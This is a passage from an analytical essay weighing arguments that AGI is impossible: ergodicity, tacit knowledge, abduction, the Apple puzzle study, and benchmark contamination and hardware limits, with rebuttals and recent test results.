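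Landgrebe and Smith could drop ergodicity and argue only that the world isn't stationary, because it keeps producing new kinds of situation. This is a better argument, since the premise is clearly true. But it shows only that a machine isn't guaranteed to do well in new situations, and it may still do well. How much a shift hurts performance depends on what has changed. A child who learned to add with apples can add kangaroos because the rule is the same, whereas the husky detector fails because it learned the wrong rule.

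*Learning Whenever Learning is Possible* (2017) studies learning without assuming that the data come from one unchanging distribution. It proves that, for learners that keep adapting to the cases they meet after training, a single method succeeds on every data source where fully general learning is possible. Theorems like this show that a changing world doesn't make learning mathematically impossible, but they assume unlimited data, so they don't show that anyone can build AGI.

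Landgrebe and Smith end by predicting that machines will fail when given sequences of tokens that did not appear in their training data. Taken literally, this is false, because most long sentences that people type into a chatbot have never been written before, and the chatbot usually replies sensibly. If they mean sequences of a wholly new kind, experiments have to test the prediction, because the mathematics of ergodicity does not establish it.

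### Universal approximation theorems

People who think neural networks could reach general intelligence sometimes cite the *universal approximation theorems*. The simplest version is about a network with one layer of units between its input and its output. Such a network computes:

g(x) = C · σ(Ax + b)

The network multiplies the input numbers *x* by a table of weights *A*, adds the numbers *b*, passes each result through a fixed curve σ, and combines the results using a second table of weights, *C*. By the theorem, as long as σ is not a polynomial, networks of this form can approximate any continuous function on a closed and bounded range of inputs to within any margin of error above zero, across the whole range. If σ is a steep S-shaped curve, for example, each unit contributes roughly a step, and enough small steps can follow any curve, as thin bars in a chart can follow the outline of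 a hill.

Landgrebe and Smith accept that the theorem shows networks can represent such functions. But they point out that training may never find the right weights, and they object that the theorem covers only fixed functions on bounded ranges. They argue that complex systems have "open, shifting domains" and that there may be no stable function to approximate.

They are right that the theorem doesn't prove that AGI is possible, but their objection doesn't show that it is impossible. People also receive a limited range of inputs, because eyes and ears respond only to certain signals. A fixed function can produce changing behaviour if its input includes what has happened so far. A language model's weights usually stay the same throughout a conversation, yet its answer to the question "Why?" depends on everything said before. A fixed function can even describe learning, by taking a system's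 present state and a new experience and giving its next state.

### Does an intelligent machine need a complete model?

Rapaport says that when Landgrebe and Smith call a model "adequate", they really mean perfect. For example, they ask for self-driving cars with the sort of reliability that a mathematical proof provides, which human drivers have never come close to. A self-driving car might have kinds of accident that people never have and still be safer, if it had fewer serious accidents in total. Landgrebe and Smith also mention chatbots that miss a pun or respond to a cry for help with a routine question, but people sometimes do both too.

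Rapaport goes further and argues that models must leave things out. He quotes the computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith, who wrote in 1985 that an agent that ignored nothing would be too overwhelmed by detail to act. On this view, people act on a partial picture of the world, and a machine could too. Rapaport also notes that the experts Landgrebe and Smith cite on complex systems, Thurner and colleagues, reject the idea that such systems can't be understood and call them "algorithmic".

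Landgrebe and Smith argue that an approximate model won't do, because in a complex system its results move away from reality exponentially. If an error doubled every minute, after an hour it would be 2⁶⁰ times as large, or about a billion billion times. This is a good reason not to trust long-range forecasts, but acting in the world rarely requires them. A driver keeps watching the road and adjusting the wheel, so she corrects most errors while they are small. Even a thermostat keeps a room at a steady temperature without any model of how the air moves, although moving air is often turbulent, and Landgrebe and Smith count turbulence as a complex system.

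They might reply that the thermostat's task is very simple, whereas a general intelligence has to cope with everything. But people have to cope with everything too, and Landgrebe and Smith agree that the brain responds adequately to non-ergodic processes. Whether the brain does this with a partial model of the world or with no model, acting intelligently in a complex world doesn't require a complete one.

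Landgrebe and Smith would say that a computer is different because it can only run models. This reply again relies on the premise that an AGI can only be built by emulating the brain, which Rapaport rejects. If a program only has to act well, the model it runs doesn't have to be of a person.

*Considering Counterarguments on the Singularity*, a post on a forum about doing good effectively, objects that people have already created complex systems they can't accurately model, including the internet and the global economy. A commenter replies that this misses the point, because the difficulty is the lack of representative data on human intelligence to train on, whether or not anyone understands that intelligence. This is probably the fairest short statement of Landgrebe and Smith's position. The commenter also wonders, as Rapaport does, whether an approximation might be enough.

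Rapaport does not claim that language models will become AGI. He thinks they only appear to understand, and that they lack real abilities to remember, reason and plan. But he says nobody has shown that these abilities are uncomputable, and he suggests combining language models with older kinds of programs that already have some of these abilities.

### New uses for old things

Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, argue that organisms do some things that no algorithm can. Their argument is about *affordances*, a term from psychology for the opportunities and obstacles that a creature with goals finds in its surroundings, such as a step it can climb or a locked door that keeps it out.

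Their main example is the engine block of a car. Its designers meant it to power the car, but it can also serve as the chassis of a tractor, a paperweight, a rack for wine bottles (which fit in the cylinders) or something to crack coconuts on. Nobody could list every possible use in advance. Nor can anyone deduce one use from another, since a block can be heavy enough to hold down paper whether or not it has sharp corners. The argument then runs as follows:

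1. A general intelligence must be able to discover new uses for things.
2. No list made in advance contains all the uses of an object, and nobody can deduce them from one another.
3. A program can only draw conclusions from the categories and rules it starts with.
4. Therefore, no program can discover a truly new use, and no program can be a general intelligence.

Roli and colleagues accept that a program could deduce the coconut trick from three facts: the block has hard, sharp corners; breakable things break when hit against such a corner; and coconuts are breakable. But they say this wouldn't count as a discovery, because the program's builders would already have put the use into it.

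Roli and colleagues also consider a robot that has to open a coconut using only an engine block. Moving at random, the robot might bump into the block and register that it is hard and sharp, or it might knock the block to the left. It has no way to tell that the first discovery will help and the second won't. It may need several helpful discoveries before it can open the coconut, with no sign until then that it is getting closer. They conclude that it could succeed only by luck.

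The second premise is true, but it doesn't support the conclusion. No list contains every English sentence either, yet a short program with a grammar and a vocabulary can generate endless new ones. Similarly, a program that knew some general facts about weight, shape, hardness and force could work out uses that its builders had never considered. Roli and colleagues would call this a new combination of old elements, not true novelty. But a person who first thinks of cracking a coconut on the corner of an engine block is also combining facts they already know, such as that the corner is hard and coconuts break. If that person has discovered something, it is hard to see why the program hasn't.

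The third premise is ambiguous. A program does follow fixed rules, but they may be rules for forming new categories. A network that learns from photographs starts with only the brightness of each pixel, and after training some of its units respond to edges or faces. Roli and colleagues reply that the designers still choose the data and the measure of success, so what the network can discover is implicit in the set-up. This is loosely true. But evolution likewise shaped our senses and made some experiences pleasant and others painful, and it doesn't follow that everything people later invented was already implicit in that set-up.

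With experience, the robot could also rely less on luck. After handling many objects, it could predict the result of an action before trying it. *Developing Intelligent Robots that Grasp Affordance* proposes a design in which a robot associates its actions with what it senses and uses those associations to recognise what an unfamiliar object could be for. The paper doesn't demonstrate the design, but it describes a way for an algorithm to do what Roli and colleagues say no algorithm can.

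Recent tests have found a more specific weakness in how models check new uses for objects. *CreativityBench* (2026) and *Advancing Creative Physical Intelligence in Large Multimodal Models* (2026) both began with trials on 100 problems that require unusual uses of everyday objects. The trials compared asking a model directly with asking it to list the objects, their parts and their properties first. In the second paper's trial, the lists helped to organise the model's reasoning, but it could still propose a plausible new use without checking that the chosen part had the physical properties it needed. The model was GPT-4.1-mini, a small model well behind the best of 2026, and another AI model marked its answers, so the result is weak evidence of what the strongest systems can do. Still, Roli and colleagues' argument implies that a program can't come up with new uses at all, whereas the reported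 fault was in checking them, which better training or a robot's own experiments might correct.

### Can an algorithm want anything?

Roli and colleagues think the underlying problem is that algorithms can't want anything. Living things constantly rebuild and repair themselves, so some events are good or bad for them, and this gives them goals. Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, likewise argues that organisms can set their own goals because they manufacture themselves. On this view, nothing is good or bad for an algorithm. Roli and colleagues add that an algorithm's outputs depend only on its inputs, not on its own history.

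The claim about history is wrong for systems that learn. A commenter in *thoughts on paper how organisms come to know the world*, a discussion on the LessWrong forum, points out that a language model's weights are a product of its training and that the text of the current conversation works as short-term memory. Two networks with the same design but different training will answer the same question differently.

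The claim about wanting is harder to assess, but AGI may not require wanting. The robot in the example already has the goal of opening the coconut, and its supposed difficulty is finding a way to do it. People often work towards goals set by others, and an engineer told to fix a leak can improvise well even if she would rather be at home. Roli and colleagues include choosing one's own goals in their definition of general intelligence, so a machine that only did what people asked would not meet it, though it could still match people across most cognitive tasks.

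They also consider the objection that nobody might be able to tell a sophisticated algorithm from a true agent by its behaviour. They concede that their argument "may be of no practical importance" if so, but reply that their theory explains more about living things than the alternative does. That is a reason to accept the theory as biology, but it doesn't show that the algorithm would be less capable.

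Their conclusion is narrower than the word "impossible" suggests. They allow that ordinary AI may develop impressive and general abilities, and that people might build intelligent robots from living cells. They compare their result to Gödel's theorem, which leaves arithmetic usable for most problems. Similarly, any particular formal model will fail to capture some of an organism's behaviour, though people can always extend the model to include what it missed. *Naturalizing relevance realization* similarly argues that no algorithm can *completely* capture how organisms pick out what is relevant to them. A machine might still capture enough of this to match people at most tasks.

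### Tacit knowledge

The scientist and philosopher Michael Polanyi introduced the term *tacit knowledge* for know-how that people can't fully put into words. Fjelland describes one of Polanyi's examples. A cyclist who starts to fall to the left turns the handlebars to the left, and stays upright by riding in a series of small curves. For a given angle of imbalance, the sharpness of the curve must be inversely proportional to the square of the speed, so a cyclist going twice as fast should turn a quarter as sharply. Few cyclists know this rule, and learning it wouldn't make them ride better.

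The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus turned this idea into an argument against AI. In 1964 the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, hired him as a consultant, and the next year he wrote it a critical report called "Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence". The leaders of RAND's AI project called the report nonsense and opposed publishing it, but once released it became the institute's most requested. Dreyfus expanded it into a book, *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). At the time, most AI researchers were trying to write down the rules behind intelligent behaviour. Dreyfus argued that this could not succeed, because a large part of human knowledge is tacit. He and his brother Stuart later argued that beginners follow explicit rules but experts mostly don't, and that experts who try to state the rules they use tend to fall back to a lower level of skill.

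This argument has held up well against programs made of handwritten rules. Landgrebe and Smith say that Dreyfus was right, although they prefer their own mathematical reasons. But the argument assumes that people have to put knowledge into words before a computer can use it, and a neural network can learn from examples instead.

Fjelland, who defends Dreyfus, accepts this point. AlphaGo, the program that beat the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go in 2016, learned first from 150,000 games between skilled players and then by playing earlier versions of itself. Go experts often choose moves by intuition and can say only that a position has "good shape". Fjelland concedes that AlphaGo showed that computers can handle tacit knowledge, but replies that it did so only in an idealised world with exact rules, not in the world where people live.

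The computer scientist Peter Denning has recently revived the argument in a more general form. Denning (2027), in *Turing's Mistake*, criticises the belief that intelligence can exist without a body. According to the publisher's announcement, *True human-level AI may be forever out of reach*, he lists five kinds of tacit knowledge that elude machine learning:

- common sense;
- everyday dealings with other people and the environment;
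- feelings and perceptions;
- performance skills;
- social and historical culture.

Denning's main argument is about what he calls the *representation problem*. Computers can process only what someone has encoded in a physical form, such as a string of bits. People can't express their tacit knowledge, and nobody knows what to measure in the body to find it, so nobody can encode it for a machine. As evidence, Denning cites Cyc, a project that began in the 1980s to write down common sense as a list of facts. After 40 years it had 25 million entries, but they weren't enough to make an expert system truly expert.

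Cyc is good evidence that people can't write common sense down. But to train a neural network, people only have to encode *examples* of a skill, such as recordings of what skilled people do, and some measure of success. Training then produces numbers that encode the skill, even if nobody knows what they mean. Denning's own example of a violinist shows that people can also pass on skills they can't describe. He says a virtuoso can't describe to a pupil how to play beautifully. Pupils still learn from virtuosos without such a description, by listening, imitating, practising and accepting correction.

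Denning also expects neural networks to develop their own tacit knowledge, which people won't be able to understand. If he is right, machines can have tacit knowledge, and the dispute is over whether it can let them do what ours lets us do. He says a robot can't grasp how a musician feels when playing beautiful music. That may be true, but it is a claim about experience. A robot might still be able to play beautifully, unless doing so requires that feeling.

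### Being in the world

Fjelland's own argument is that "computers are not in the world". They have no body, childhood or culture, and he thinks that without these they can't acquire human-like intelligence. One reason he gives is that intelligence requires knowing what causes what. Correlations aren't enough. For example, the price of petrol has risen along with his age, but neither causes the other. People learn about causes by intervening. During a cholera epidemic in London around 1850, the physician John Snow suspected the water, and the epidemic ended after he had a contaminated pump sealed. Fjelland says computers can't intervene in the world.

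Some computers can carry out experiments. A robot that pushes a cup and records what happens is doing a small one, and so is a program that changes a line of code and runs the tests again. People can also learn about causes without experimenting. Most of us know that smoking causes cancer because we read it or heard it from others. As further evidence, Fjelland presents a conversation with the chatbot Mitsuku, which called a question about shaking hands dumb but couldn't explain why. Mitsuku won an annual prize for the most human-like program several times between 2013 and 2019. Today's language models don't have hands either, but they can explain why the question is odd.

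Fjelland's argument about culture is stronger. He retells a story by the writer Theodore Roszak about a skilled and hard-working psychiatrist whose patients all get worse. They have nightmares, suicidal thoughts and a fear that people are watching them and will hurt them. Then Roszak reveals that the office is in the Buchenwald concentration camp and the patients are prisoners. Nobody could understand these patients from facts about their brains without knowing where they are. Fjelland concludes that people understand one another because they share a world.

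The story shows that context matters, but most of its readers have never been in a concentration camp and learn the context from a few written words. Fjelland would answer that they can do this only because they already know fear and confinement from their own lives. That may be how people do it, but it doesn't rule out gaining the same knowledge by reading a vast amount of what people have written about their lives. People who have been blind or paralysed from birth learn to talk and reason about many things they have never seen or done, which shows that understanding something doesn't always require direct experience of it. However, they still have bodies and grow up among other people, so their example doesn't show that a mind could do without either.

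How much physical skill matters to AGI depends on the definition. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition leaves out physical work, so a system could meet it without being able to ride a bicycle. Dreyfus and Fjelland would say that thought itself depends on bodily skill. If they are right, systems without bodies should also do badly at tasks that seem purely mental, which researchers can test.

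Landgrebe and Smith say that even machines with bodies can't learn skills that nobody can describe. They argue that practical intelligence operates below the level of consciousness, and that "no pertinent training data could ever be made available" for it. But sensors can record movements and forces that people are not aware of. Fjelland names walking as a skill that people can't describe accurately. Roli and colleagues doubt that robots can be generally intelligent, but they report that a four-legged robot can learn to walk. A neural network controls the robot's legs, using the forces it senses from the ground, and develops a fast and steady gait. Its designers choose a measure of success, such as forward speed, but they don't have to tell it how to walk. So a machine can learn at least one skill without anyone putting it into words, although a gait is repetitive and much simpler than what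 people do with their hands.

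## Do the limits of current systems show that AGI is out of reach?

Many people who doubt that AGI is possible base their case more on the mistakes and building costs of today's systems than on theorems. Their opponents often reply that experts have declared many things impossible shortly before somebody did them.

### Past verdicts of impossibility

In October 1903, two months before the Wright brothers flew, the American astronomer Simon Newcomb argued that no practical flying machine could be built from known materials and engines. Part of his reasoning was sound geometry. Doubling every dimension of a flying machine gives its wings four times the area but makes it eight times as heavy, so a large machine should be harder to lift than a small one. But a large aeroplane doesn't have to be a scaled-up copy of a small one, and a wing produces more lift when it moves faster.

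In a speech in September 1933, the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". He was thinking of the method he knew, firing particles at nuclei, which uses far more energy than it releases because most of the particles miss. The physicist Leo Szilard read a newspaper report of the speech and soon thought of a different method, a chain reaction in which each nuclear reaction releases particles that set off more. The first nuclear reactor, which used such a chain reaction, ran in 1942.

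AI researchers tell a similar story about Dreyfus. In a 1965 report for RAND, he scorned chess programs, one of which had lost to a ten-year-old. Two years later he played Mac Hack, a program written at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and lost. He protested that he had only described the programs of the time and had never claimed that computers could not play chess. This is fair, but many readers had taken his description for a prediction, and people still make that mistake with lists of what AI can't do.

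Some claims of impossibility have held up. In 1775 the French Academy of Sciences announced that it would no longer examine designs for perpetual motion machines, and nobody has built one since. Physicists later showed that no design could work, because energy is conserved in every machine. Newcomb and Rutherford had no law that ruled out every design. They knew why the existing methods failed and assumed that other methods would fail too.

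A list of failed verdicts can't show how often such verdicts fail, because people retell the embarrassing ones and forget the rest. It is also easy to make an opposite list of failed promises. *Can Machines Have Common Sense?*, a New Atlantis review of a book on the limits of AI, quotes two pioneers of the field whose predictions were wrong. The economist Herbert Simon predicted that machines would be able to do any human work "within twenty years", and the computer scientist Marvin Minsky expected researchers to have substantially solved the problem of creating AI "within a generation". The record does show that an expert's confidence is weak evidence without a reason that applies to every possible design.

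### Marcus on scaling

Gary Marcus's main target is *scaling*, the practice of improving AI models by making them bigger and training them on more data with more computing power. Researchers have found that a language model's errors in predicting text fall smoothly as these quantities grow. The relationship is roughly

L = a × C^(−b)

Here *L* is the part of the error that training can remove, *C* is the computation used in training, and *a* and *b* are constants that researchers measure by experiment. If *b* is 0.05, halving *L* takes 2²⁰, or about a million, times as much computation.

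According to R&D World, Marcus said at the Royal Society in October 2025 that these scaling laws are only empirical observations, like Moore's Law, the trend for the number of transistors on a chip to double about every two years. He added that Moore's Law "ran out". He had argued in 2022 that scaling would not solve the core problems of AI, and he said that two models released in 2025, Meta's Llama 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5, were disappointments that supported his argument.

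Marcus is right that scaling laws are not laws of nature. The trend they describe could stop, but that gives no indication of when. The trend is also in prediction error, which doesn't translate directly into abilities. Two disappointing models are weak evidence of a permanent limit, especially as later models have done much better on several of the tests that sceptics cited in 2025.

His other argument is that the failures are structural. He says models do badly on material unlike their training data, citing examples such as image generators that draw five hands when asked for three. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, largely agrees about the failures. He calls the technology "very jagged", superhuman at some tasks and poor at others that anyone can do. But he says he is "70 to 80%" of the way to believing that AGI is here, and he expects the remaining gaps to close within a couple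 of years.

A failure can also have a trivial cause. Tim Dettmers, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI, found one in 2024 while working on *SWE-bench*, a benchmark in which a model has to fix reported bugs in real software. A small, freely available model scored about 0% when the best commercial models scored around 30%. Dettmers read its attempts and found that it kept miscopying the names of functions, so its commands referred to things that didn't exist. He added a search that matched each garbled name to the nearest real one, and the score rose to 7%. Ensuring that every command ended with the right closing marker raised it to 14%. Further changes of this kind took it to 24%, nearly level with GPT-4o, a much larger model from OpenAI. The first two fixes changed only the software around the model, so the original 0% was weak evidence of whether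 the model could find and repair a bug.

### Larson on inference

The book under review in The New Atlantis is Erik Larson's *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* (2021). Larson, a computer scientist and entrepreneur, builds his case on three forms of inference that the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce distinguished:

- *Deduction* draws conclusions that must be true if the premises are. Early AI programs, with their handwritten rules, worked this way.
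- *Induction* generalises from many examples, as machine learning does.
- *Abduction* guesses at an explanation for something puzzling.

One of Larson's examples of abduction comes from Edgar Allan Poe's story "The Murders in the Rue Morgue". A detective considers a body stuffed up a chimney, money left in plain sight and a voice in a language no witness can identify, and guesses that the killer was an orangutan. He had no rule that led to this answer and no similar cases to generalise from. Larson argues that people make abductive guesses all the time, that nobody knows how to program a machine to do so, and that AGI will therefore need a fundamental breakthrough.

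Larson's argument is weakest where it infers what a system can do from how people made it. Training a neural network is a form of induction, but the trained network may still produce good explanations. Natural selection isn't abduction either, yet it produced people who can reason abductively. Larson also defines abduction so broadly that machines already do some of it. He follows Peirce in counting the recognition of an azalea as an abductive guess from raw sense data, and image classifiers can recognise flowers. Fixing a bug is closer to detective work. Dettmers describes how commercial coding models read the report of a fault, search the code for a likely cause, write a short program that reproduces the fault, and revise their fix until the fault disappears. This process involves guessing at an explanation and then testing it, although a bug is a much more clearly defined problem than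 a murder.

Larson could reply that these are easy cases and that leaps like Copernicus's are different in kind. But few people make such leaps, so a machine could match most of us without them. Larson himself calls human-level AI a "scientific unknown" and does not claim that it is impossible.

### Apple's puzzle experiment

In June 2025 six Apple researchers published *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee et al., 2025), probably the study that sceptics have cited most since. They tested *reasoning models*, which are language models trained to write out long working before they answer. They used four puzzles whose difficulty they could raise one step at a time. In the best known, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third as a resting place. Only one disk may move at a time, and a larger disk may never sit on a smaller one. With *n* disks,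 the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. The other puzzles involved jumping checkers, stacking blocks and ferrying people across a river. The models had to list every move, and a simulator checked the lists.

Shojaee and colleagues compared reasoning models with ordinary versions of the same models on puzzles of increasing difficulty. The ordinary versions did as well or better on the easiest puzzles, the reasoning models did better on harder ones, and both scored zero beyond a certain puzzle size. As the puzzles approached that size, the reasoning models began to write less working, although they had room for more. Giving them the correct procedure for the Tower of Hanoi, one of the puzzles, made little difference.

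The replies came within weeks. In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Alex Lawsen, who listed an AI model as his co-author, made three objections:

1. Some solutions were too long for the models to write out in the space available, and the models sometimes said so and stopped.
2. Some of the river puzzles had no solution. With six or more pairs of people and a boat that holds three, nobody can get everyone across under the rules, yet the study counted these as failures.
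3. When Lawsen asked models for a short program that solves the Tower of Hanoi, instead of a list of moves, they did well with 15 disks.

Lawsen later said that the paper had begun as a joke and contained mistakes, but its point about the river puzzles was correct. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiments more carefully in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. Models could solve river puzzles with more than 100 pairs of people once the researchers left out the impossible puzzles. But they still went wrong in the Tower of Hanoi at around eight disks. An eight-disk solution takes only 255 moves, so lack of space can't be the whole explanation.

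A sudden collapse like this doesn't have to mean that reasoning has broken down. Suppose a model makes each move correctly 99% of the time, however many disks there are, and never goes back to correct a mistake. Its chance of a perfect solution is 0.99 multiplied by itself once for every move:

| Disks | Moves | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 93% |
| 5 | 31 | 73% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% |
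| 8 | 255 | 8% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% |

Scores would fall from nearly perfect to nearly zero within a few disks, even if the model were equally accurate on every move. A constant error rate can't explain why the models wrote out less reasoning on the hardest puzzles, and a person who knew the procedure would check for mistakes. But few people could write out 1,023 moves without a mistake either, and most would prefer to write a program to generate them.

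Landgrebe and Smith cite the Apple study as evidence that machines can't cope with sequences that are missing from their training data. The results fit this explanation poorly. The models failed at the Tower of Hanoi, whose solution appears in many textbooks and web pages, but solved river crossings with more than 100 pairs of people, which are surely much rarer. The experiments show that reasoning models from early 2025 were unreliable over long sequences of exact steps, but they give no reason to think that all future machines will be.

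### Rising test scores

Sceptics also point to tests on which AI systems make no progress. *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, used the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark in this way. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. People find most of them manageable. The seven OpenAI models listed in the essay, from GPT-2 to o3-mini, all scored 0.0%. Only two newer systems had scored above zero, both below 5%. The essay concluded that nobody could draw a trend towards AGI from these scores.

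A reader replied that exponential or faster growth looks just like this at first. Later scores supported the reader. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, reported a score of 3.0% for a leading model in May 2025. By July 2026 the top score was 92.5%.

The long run of zeros had been misleading because a solver gets no credit for a nearly correct grid, so a model could get much better at finding rules without completing a single puzzle. Companies also had good reason to practise on similar puzzles once the test became well known, so some of the rise may reflect skill at ARC puzzles more than a general ability to find rules. ARC Prize has since moved on to a new test, ARC-AGI-3, which uses interactive games.

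Scores in mathematics have risen just as fast. Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a benchmark run by the research group Epoch AI, contains problems that can take a specialist days or weeks to solve. The best model solved about 5% of them when the tier launched in July 2025. About 14 months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6%, according to *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology news site QbitAI. The model then solved the only problem that no AI system had yet solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning that it can no longer distinguish strong models from stronger ones.

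The two FrontierMath scores are not strictly comparable, because the first was on the original 50 problems and the second was on a corrected set of 43. Epoch issued the corrected set in June 2026 after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. But the corrections can't account for most of the change in scores. Even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to answer correctly, the best model of July 2025 would still have solved fewer than one in ten of the rest.

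These results refute the claim that AI systems had stopped improving at abstract puzzles and hard mathematics. They don't show that AGI has arrived or is certain to arrive. A FrontierMath problem is a clear question with a single answer that a computer can check, whereas much of a mathematician's work is finding a question worth asking.

### Leaked answers and faulty tests

Landgrebe and Smith doubt that such scores measure ability at all. Their main worry is *contamination*, which occurs when a test's questions or answers get into a model's training data. Language models learn from much of the public web, so any published test may be included. They cite an experiment in which researchers hid one of the *wrong* options in a multiple-choice question and asked models to fill it in. Some commercial models could, which suggests they had seen the question before, since knowing the subject would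 not help much. They also cite a review of 55 studies that found no consistently reliable way to detect contamination.

They connect this to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. One of their examples is Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. Some companies privately tested many versions of a model there and published only the best result. If ten equally good versions take a noisy test, the highest score will usually overstate the model's ability.

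Their most detailed example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 SWE-bench problems that human programmers had checked. The leading models scored close to 80% on it. In February 2026, OpenAI announced it would stop reporting the results. It had audited 138 problems that a strong model often failed, and found serious flaws in the tests or problem descriptions for 59.4% of them. It also found that models from several companies could reproduce some of the official solutions from memory.

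Contamination makes a model look better than it is, but many of the flawed tests have the opposite effect because they rejected fixes that worked. The audit's 59.4% comes to 82 problems, or about 16% of the full set, so a perfect programmer who had never seen the answers might score only about 84%. A model that scored well above that would probably be reproducing memorised solutions or guessing what the faulty tests required.

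The leading models at first scored only about 23% on SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark that includes private code. Landgrebe and Smith point out that its tasks are also longer and harder, so contamination explains only part of the gap, and nobody knows how much.

They write that it would be a mistake to conclude that faulty benchmarks vindicate their thesis that no machine will ever achieve AGI, because a bad test of an ability does not show that the ability is missing. The audits also concern only particular tests.

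Contamination is also a poor explanation for the fastest gains. ARC Prize scores the leading models on puzzles it doesn't publish. Epoch keeps most FrontierMath problems private too, but OpenAI paid for the benchmark and has had access to many of the problems and solutions, which is a good reason to treat OpenAI's own results with some caution.

### Problems that nobody had solved

A better defence against leaks is to use questions whose answers nobody knows. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left more than a thousand problems, from minor curiosities to some of the hardest questions about whole numbers, and many are still open. In September 2026 Epoch AI released a set of 68 open Erdős problems to test AI systems. In a run with a fixed budget, AI solved two of them.

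Even an open problem may already have a published solution. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs the website that lists the problems, replied that the model had only found published solutions he hadn't known about. The website described a problem as open if Bloom knew of no solution. Finding the papers was useful, but it wasn't new mathematics. Anyone who claims that an AI has solved an open problem therefore needs to search the literature as well as check the proof.

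Nobody had solved any of the 68 problems when the test began, though some had probably had little attention, so solving two is a better result than the same score would be on a school exam. Most mathematicians would do no better on the other 66. If the two solutions are really new, they are evidence against the view that language models can only repeat or lightly rearrange what they have read. They don't show how well the systems would do at research in general, and because the budget was fixed, the same systems might solve more problems with more time.

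Companies make larger claims. Brockman said in 2026 that a physicist gave an OpenAI model a problem he had been working on for some time, and had a solution 12 hours later. A company's account of its own product needs independent checking, and other experts can usually check the solution to a problem in physics or mathematics.

### The argument from hardware

Dettmers accepts that current systems are useful. His reasons for doubting AGI are about chips and money. In *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (2025), he complains that people who write about AGI treat computation as an abstract idea, when it happens in physical devices. His argument has four main steps:

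1. A computer has to move data as well as do arithmetic on it. Smaller transistors have made arithmetic very cheap, but moving data between memory and processor has improved much more slowly. A chip that calculates faster than its memory can supply numbers is wasting its speed.
2. Steady progress needs exponentially growing resources. Each further improvement of the same size costs several times as much as the last.
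3. Until recently, better *GPUs*, the chips that train and run most AI models, offset this growth in cost. But GPUs reached their best performance for the money around 2018. Since then, manufacturers have relied on improvements they can make only once, such as doing arithmetic with 16-bit numbers, then 8-bit and then 4-bit ones.
4. These improvements are nearly used up, so AI companies now have to bear the exponential cost themselves. This leaves "maybe one, maybe two more years of scaling".

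The second step follows from a scaling law of the kind Marcus discusses, under which each halving of the error multiplies the computation needed by the same factor.

The third step is partly right. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, measured how fast the products of the leading manufacturer improved from the mid-2000s to 2025:

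| Measure | Time to double |
|---|---|
| Speed of 16-bit arithmetic | 1.43 years |
| Speed of 32-bit arithmetic | 1.67 years |
| Size and speed of memory | about 3.3 to 3.4 years |
| Price | 5.03 years |
| Power consumption | 15 years |

Dividing speed by price gives a rough measure of value for money. By this measure, the 16-bit arithmetic that a dollar buys has doubled about every two years, while the memory speed that a dollar buys has doubled about every ten. This fits Dettmers's complaint about memory. Del Sozzo and colleagues agree with him that manufacturers can't go on gaining speed by using numbers with fewer bits. But their figure for 16-bit arithmetic shows fast progress even without the gains from 8-bit and 4-bit numbers. An average over two decades can't show whether progress has slowed since 2018, let alone that it is over.

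Dan Fu, who works on making AI software run efficiently, published a reply called "Yes, AGI Can Happen". According to his employer's summary, Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), he argues that the chips in today's largest training runs often do only about 20% of the arithmetic they are capable of, and that chips running finished models often do less than 10%. He also argues that existing models were trained on older chips, so they don't yet reflect the newest clusters of more than 100,000 GPUs.

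If training runs use 20% of the available arithmetic, perfect software would make them five times as fast, but companies can make that gain only once, like the improvements on Dettmers's list. Dettmers can also reply that much of the unused arithmetic is unusable, because memory can't deliver the numbers quickly enough. Fu thinks better software can get round much of this. In their debate on The MAD Podcast, *The End of GPU Scaling?* (January 2026), the two agreed that AI agents, which carry out tasks of many steps by themselves, are already valuable. Fu said that agents could now help to write the low-level code that makes GPUs run fast, which he regards as one of the hardest kinds of programming.

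Even if individual chips stop improving, people can build more powerful computers by combining many of them. Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* describes a model in which GPU progress stops between 2027 and 2035, because transistors can't get any smaller. By then a GPU would perform between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ operations per second. The State of Brain Emulation project estimates that running a simplified model of a whole human brain would take about 10¹⁹ operations per second. If both estimates are right, 10,000 to 100,000 of those GPUs could do enough arithmetic to run the model, and Fu's new clusters are already that big. However, moving data among so many chips would slow them down, and nobody has a brain model to run on them.

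Dettmers's own examples point to another gap in the argument. He observes that the Chinese companies Moonshot AI and Z.ai have come close to matching the best models with far fewer resources than their American rivals, and that a company with better ideas might overtake everyone. If so, progress depends on ideas as well as chips, and a limit on chips doesn't imply a limit on AI. He thinks new ideas in a mature field bring only small gains. He bases this largely on physics, where experiments have become enormously expensive and new theories rare. It is hard to judge from within the current period whether AI has reached the same stage.

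His forecast can also be tested. He wrote in December 2025 that AI progress might be reaching a plateau. The highest scores on ARC-AGI-2 and FrontierMath came in the following ten months, so there was no plateau on those tests. The two years he allowed for further scaling don't run out until the end of 2027.

### Money

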